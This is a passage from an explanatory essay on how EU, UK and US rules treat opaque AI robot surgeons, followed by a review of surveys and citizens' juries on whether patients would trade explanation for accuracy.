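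The more important dispute was about whether these duties should apply to devices at all. Annex I of the AI Act lists existing product laws in two sections. Products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but that the final compromise did not include the change.

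Device manufacturers had wanted a single set of rules. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already contains equivalent ones for AI. Manufacturers may eventually get some relief, but would have to meet similar requirements under the MDR.

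The AI Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify who benefits from this exemption. A company could therefore launch a robot in July 2028 and avoid Articles 13 and 14 as long as it did not significantly change the design. That gives it a reason to rush the launch and then delay improvements, neither of which is good for patients.

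Medical devices could still move from Section A to Section B through a separate reform of the MDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform might take devices out of the AI Act with little notice. Its members earn money by testing products, so, like the manufacturers who complained, they have a financial interest in the outcome.

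In early December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee approved a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)), and the member states must also agree. As of 5 December, the law still requires effective human oversight of robot surgeons from August 2028, but the EU may remove that requirement before then.

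### What the British regulator learned about explanations

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, whose device rules come from older EU directives. Great Britain still accepts devices with a CE mark, so a robot certified in the EU could reach British hospitals too. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has a programme called the AI Airlock, in which it works with developers on real products to find where the existing rules cause problems.

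In March 2025 the Airlock held a workshop on explainability for regulators, doctors, academics and companies. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* stresses that the findings are not formal policy. Participants agreed that different people need different explanations. A regulator needs to know how a model behaves across all its cases, while a doctor wants to know why it gave a particular answer for a particular patient. Most patients want to understand how someone reached a decision about their health, without the technical details. Too much explanation can confuse people and lower their confidence.

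The main example was OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One part extracts facts from the patient's records and another matches them to treatments, using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. Its developers explain the system with charts, a written statement and a step-by-step account of each recommendation. Participants wanted that account to state which information was missing, because a doctor can't tell from a list of facts what the program failed to find. For instance, the record might not mention that a patient told her doctor she can't travel for daily treatment.

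Participants were less confident about post-hoc methods such as LIME, which rely on models that also need explaining. They also worried about using one AI to check another. If a second system disagrees with a robot about which duct to cut, somebody has to decide which is right, and both may be wrong. The robot can at least stop when this happens, but a doctor with two conflicting diagnoses still has to choose a treatment.

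The report is inconsistent about whether explainability reduces performance. It lists the conflict between interpretability and accuracy as a myth, as Rudin does, but its summary describes a continuing tension between performance and explainability. It also cites a British and American standard under which a manufacturer that can't make an opaque system fully explainable should justify this and reduce the risks in other ways. A robot's maker might justify the opacity by the robot's higher cure rate, and offer alarms and a supervising surgeon as safeguards. The workshop collected opinions and did not test whether any explanation made doctors more accurate, so it is weaker evidence on that question than the experiments with heat maps.

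### Learner plates for medical AI

The MHRA also set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main recommendation is that hospitals first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits, and that the MHRA authorise it more fully once it has proved safe in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up a device's safety record, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

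Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* describes the Commission's proposal that autonomous systems should demonstrate their ability over time before taking on more complex work, as health professionals do. A robot surgeon might begin by marking where it would cut, then close wounds, and only later remove tumours far from any major nerve.

Each stage, like a trial, would need a great many operations to rule out rare disasters, and an update could change a robot that had already passed. The MHRA would therefore need a rule for when a robot has to return to an earlier stage.

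According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the National Commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't carry the full responsibility for a system after it goes into use. This would especially help a surgeon supervising a robot too fast for her to stop. The Commission also wants health departments to ensure that patients can get redress for poor care. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed the Commission's call for guidance on human factors, meaning how people use and misuse equipment.

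None of the Commission's main recommendations would require a system to give a reason for each decision. But its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", and that the recommendations deliver this. If the government takes that literally, a robot could pass every stage and still never be allowed to operate alone. The government published its response on 6 October 2026, but the recommendations don't bind manufacturers until the government or the MHRA turns them into rules.

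### What each system asks for

The table compares the requirements for a high-risk robot surgeon. The last row contains proposals, not law.

| | Evidence of results | Information for users | Human control | Reasons for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Instructions and warnings | No general rule, but the FDA can set conditions | Not required |
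| EU device regulation | Clinical evaluation, normally with a study in patients | Instructions, plus a public summary of safety and results | No general rule, but may be needed to reduce risk | Not required |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Tests of accuracy and reliability | Enough to interpret and properly use the output | Effective oversight required | Not required on the looser reading |
| UK Commission | Results from supervised use, then continuous monitoring | Clearer information for users and the public | Close supervision at first | Not among the main recommendations |

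On the most plausible reading, none of these legal systems would make Hinton's surgeon illegal just because it is opaque. Even the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover medical devices. Australia may be an exception, if Prince and Savulescu are right that its regulator prohibits black-box AI.

The EU and the FDA differ most clearly over human control. The FDA could approve a robot that nobody could stop in time, if its results were good enough. From August 2028 the EU could refuse that robot even if it cured 90% of patients. The EU could also refuse a robot whose decisions were all perfectly readable, if the surgeon had no time to read them. To sell one design in both markets, a manufacturer would have to build in the pauses, the display and the safe stop for Europe, and American patients would probably get them too.

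## What patients and the public choose between accuracy and explanation

Surveys mostly confirm Henrietta Hughes's claim that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them. But results differ on whether people would give up accuracy to get an explanation, largely because researchers have asked different questions.

The closest thing to a vote on Hinton's question took place at the conference that Rudin and Radin described in 2019. A speaker asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but whose patients had a 15% chance of dying, and an opaque robot with a 2% chance of failure. All but one person chose the robot. People at an AI conference aren't typical patients, but they had exact figures to compare, which surveys of the public rarely provide.

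### Studies in which accuracy came first

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the early studies, people rated how important it was that AI could explain its decisions, even if it was accurate. The average rating across 20 uses of AI was about 3.7 out of 5, with parole decisions rated highest and software that organises photographs lowest. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 60% to 90%.

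In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. They did this for five uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a vaccine or a job. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high.

The lean towards accuracy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied), so many people probably leaned towards explanation. The wording may also have favoured accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are.

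Two British citizens' juries favoured accuracy much more strongly, at least in health care. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses and discuss a policy question before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes juries of 18 people each in Manchester and Coventry, which met for five days in February 2019. The jurors chose between three AI systems in four situations, and the table gives their votes.

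| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Hiring | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors saw little use for an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, since patients don't usually get one now. But an explanation can help a rejected job applicant do better next time and an offender learn what to change. Jurors also thought that data about hiring and crime were more likely to be biased.

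In the kidney vote, 33 of 36 jurors chose the opaque system. This is surprising because even defenders of opaque AI such as Prince and Savulescu make an exception for rationing scarce treatment. One juror called the system the fairest because it considered only how well the organ suited the patient. Another worried that its data would favour people who were already healthier.

The witnesses may have contributed to the difference between health care and the other fields. For the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. For hiring and criminal justice, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from anyone a system had rejected.

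### Studies in which explanation came first

A Danish study seems to show the opposite. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, ran a choice experiment with 1,027 adults. Each person saw 12 sets of three imaginary AI systems for diagnosis or treatment and picked one or none from each set. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers used the choices to work out how much each feature mattered. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore in 2023.

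| Feature | Weight in Denmark | Weight in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well the decision can be explained | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How well it performs compared with a doctor | 6.6% | About 9% |

The rest of the weight went to the severity of the illness and to whether the AI suggested a diagnosis or a treatment.

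Performance has such a low weight partly because of how researchers calculate the weights. For each person, the formula is roughly

weight of a feature = (value of its best option − value of its worst option) ÷ (sum of these differences for all features)

A feature therefore gets a low weight if its best and worst options are close together. The performance options ranged from "equally good" as a doctor's to "significantly better", while the explanation options ranged from as good as a doctor's to none. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some of the systems had performed worse than a doctor.

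Even so, the Danes valued explanation over extra performance. Going from a doctor's level of explanation to none lowered an AI's score by 1.94 points on the researchers' scale, while going from equal to significantly better performance raised it by only 0.59. The average respondent would therefore have preferred an AI that matched a doctor in both performance and explanation to one that performed significantly better but gave no explanation.

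The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. About 70% preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decisions they could follow, and 30% preferred one with "a higher accuracy" whose decisions they could not. The share preferring the explainable AI was 81% in South America and 63% in Asia. The respondents were patients who were already at the hospitals, mostly in radiology departments, and agreed to fill in a form, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations.

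People with skin conditions seem to be more evenly divided. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper, cites a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. About 42% of the patients said they would not rely on AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decision.

### The illusion of understanding a doctor

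Some people avoid medical AI for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people preferred human care partly because they feared a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, or when the patient was somebody else.

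Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge identified another cause in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), which reported five experiments with 2,699 people. People find algorithms hard to understand, but they also overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. For example, someone may feel sure she knows how a doctor recognises skin cancer until she has to write down the steps.

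In one experiment, people rated their understanding of a doctor's decision at 5.3 out of 7 and of an algorithm's at 4.2. After a brief intervention to improve their understanding, the ratings were 5.8 and 5.7, and people were about equally willing to use either. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021) also reports that such interventions made people more willing to use medical AI.

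A patient who chooses a human surgeon because "at least I know what she's doing" may be overestimating how well they understand the surgeon, since surgeons can't explain many of their own movements. But the interventions worked by making people feel that they understood, and a company could use a well-written leaflet to create the same feeling about a bad robot.

### What people say about robot surgeons

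Researchers have studied autonomous surgery much less. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, surveyed 1,221 Americans online. Respondents were more positive about robots that a surgeon controls, or that only guide the surgeon, than about robots that operate by themselves. The survey dates from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

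Shen and colleagues conclude that attitudes depend mainly on safety, reliability and efficiency. The evidence for safety and reliability is weak, because people's answers to the different questions about each were barely consistent with one another. The survey also gave no success rates, so it can't show how many people would change their minds if they knew the autonomous robot cured more patients.

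In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) report interviews conducted between April and July 2025 with 50 people who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot does some things without the surgeon's control, but only 14% were that willing if the robot would control decisions that could leave them disabled. All 50 expected a surgeon to be in the room.

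These patients wanted a lot of information before agreeing. From a list of 18 topics, 98% chose how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% chose the risk of unexpected complications and 78% chose evidence that such robots work. The list didn't include the robot's reasons for individual decisions, so the interviews can't show how many patients would have asked for them. The interviewers also began by describing the possible benefits of such robots, which may have made patients more willing to agree.

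*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, about diagnosing a rash rather than surgery. In it, 3,000 American adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI would make the diagnosis. The AI's performance had the largest effect, with people about 33 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that was better than a specialist than one that was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence made people 18 points more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval 11 points.

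Much of that effect came from avoiding a bad AI. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only about 13 points, less than having a clinician present. This helps explain the Danish result. People care a great deal about performance while it might be worse than a doctor's, and less once they know it isn't. Bracic and colleagues did not test explanations, so their experiment can't show whether people would trade performance for explanations.

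The surveys published in 2025 and 2026 haven't settled whether people prefer accuracy or explanation. Busch and Toh and their colleagues found a preference for explanation, but nobody seems to have repeated the British juries for surgery. People more consistently want a doctor to stay involved.

### Why the answers differ

Vague descriptions of accuracy may explain much of the preference for explainable AI in the survey by Busch and colleagues. A patient who reads "high" and "higher" might imagine 95% and 96%, or 80% and 90%. If she would give up two percentage points of accuracy for an explanation, but not ten, she could reasonably choose the explainable AI in the survey and still choose Hinton's robot. If most of the 70% think as she does, their answers are compatible with a large majority for the robot. Researchers could test this by varying the robot's cure rate and recording where each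 person switches.

Patients who choose the robot in Hinton's question also give up a human doctor, not only an explanation. A patient who turns the robot down may want a surgeon who takes responsibility for her, which seems to be a separate wish from wanting to hear reasons, and she may not care much about the reasons. In one of their studies, Nussberger and colleagues found that people wanted explanations about equally whether an AI made the decision or only advised a person. An experiment on surgery could separate these wishes by adding a robot that explains its decisions and has the same cure rate as the opaque one, since anyone who rejected both robots would not be objecting to opacity.

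High stakes made participants in the slider studies favour accuracy, but made the surgical patients less willing to give a robot control. This may be because the two groups differed in how much they trusted the machine. Nussberger and colleagues told participants how accurate the AI was, whereas the patients at Vanderbilt worried about glitches, power cuts and hackers. Patients who doubt that a robot is as good as its maker claims have more reason to want a surgeon nearby when a mistake could disable them.

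People may also choose differently for themselves than for a health system. The British jurors voted on which system the National Health Service should choose in the medical cases, while the Danes imagined a diagnosis or treatment of their own. Someone choosing for 10,000 patients can picture 1,000 extra cures, while someone choosing for herself gets somewhat better odds from an operation that nobody can explain to her. This fits Longoni and her co-authors' finding that people were less reluctant on behalf of others. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the respondents in the rash experiment also chose for themselves and still gave performance a lot of weight. The jurors also had days to hear evidence and question witnesses, while most survey respondents had a few minutes.

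### What regulators should do with these preferences

The Danish and British researchers drew nearly opposite lessons for policy. Ploug and colleagues want policy to prioritize AI that can explain itself as well as a doctor can and that leaves a doctor responsible. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a right to an explanation in all circumstances might conflict with citizens' preferences and interests. A regulator that cites public opinion therefore has to say which question the public was asked.

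Ploug and colleagues give two reasons to consider people's preferences. Respecting autonomy means letting people pursue their own interests, and officials in a democracy should represent the public. The appeal to autonomy supports each patient's choice about her own body, while the appeal to democracy supports giving a majority some power over everyone. Ploug and colleagues accept that ethical, legal and professional concerns count too.

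The case for following a preference is strongest when a patient refuses the robot for herself. She doesn't need a good reason, any more than she does for refusing other treatment. Suppose 10,000 people a year need the operation and 30% refuse the robot. At Hinton's cure rates, about 300 fewer people would be cured than if everyone accepted it, and all 300 would be people who refused. Banning the robot would leave about 1,000 more people uncured than if everyone accepted it, and about 700 of them would have wanted the robot.

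A right to refuse a robot surgeon is of little use if no human surgeon is available. Some of the patients Wu and colleagues interviewed feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose their skills. If human surgeons do only 3,000 of the 10,000 operations, they will get less practice, and their cure rate may fall below 80%. A health system that promises patients a choice would have to pay to keep enough surgeons in practice, perhaps by sending all the patients who choose a human surgeon to a few hospitals.

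A majority's wish to ban the robot deserves less weight than people's preferences about their own care. None of these studies asked whether opaque AI should be illegal, and people who prefer an explainable system for themselves may not want to deny others an opaque one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people should have "external" preferences, and argued that counting them alongside people's preferences about their own lives counts some people twice. If 70 voters dislike opaque surgery and 30 want it, the 70 can all refuse it, and a ban would add nothing to their own care.

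The majority may still have its own interests at stake. Taxpayers can object to paying for the robot, and people who would never choose it can worry that there will soon be no skilled surgeons left to treat them. These are good reasons for a legislature to limit spending or to require hospitals to keep surgeons in practice. They would justify a ban only if those measures failed.

People whose preferences rest on a mistake need better information. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 21% of 747 people believed that hand-controlled surgical robots could act autonomously. A regulator can learn little from these people's opposition about what they would think of the real machine. A patient who thinks she understands how her surgeon decides where to cut should also hear what surgeons can and can't explain. If she still prefers the human, nobody should treat her preference as an error,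 because she may want a surgeon who can answer for the result.

People can also be mistaken in the robot's favour, for instance by believing a cure rate that comes from eight operations on pig organs. Nussberger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's idea of "intellectual debt", which builds up when people use answers they don't yet understand. Their participants were most willing to take on this debt when the stakes were high, which is also when an unexpected failure would do the most damage. A regulator would be inconsistent if it corrected only the mistakes that make people reject AI.

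Popularity also cannot replace evidence that the robot works. In the rash experiment, FDA approval made people more likely to choose an AI, presumably because they took approval as a sign of quality. If the FDA then accepted weaker evidence because patients seemed willing to use the robot, it would be relying on the judgement of people who were counting on the FDA to assess the robot's quality.

Preferences are more useful for weighing benefits and harms that a trial has already measured. In January 2015, the FDA approved an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals along a nerve between the brain and the stomach, even though the implant had missed its main weight-loss target in the trial. The agency took into account a survey showing that some patients would accept the risks for the weight loss they could expect. The agency did not need evidence that most people with obesity wanted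 the implant. For a robot like Nora's, a regulator could likewise survey people with the cancer to find out how many would accept the extra risk of facial paralysis for the higher cure rate, and on what terms.
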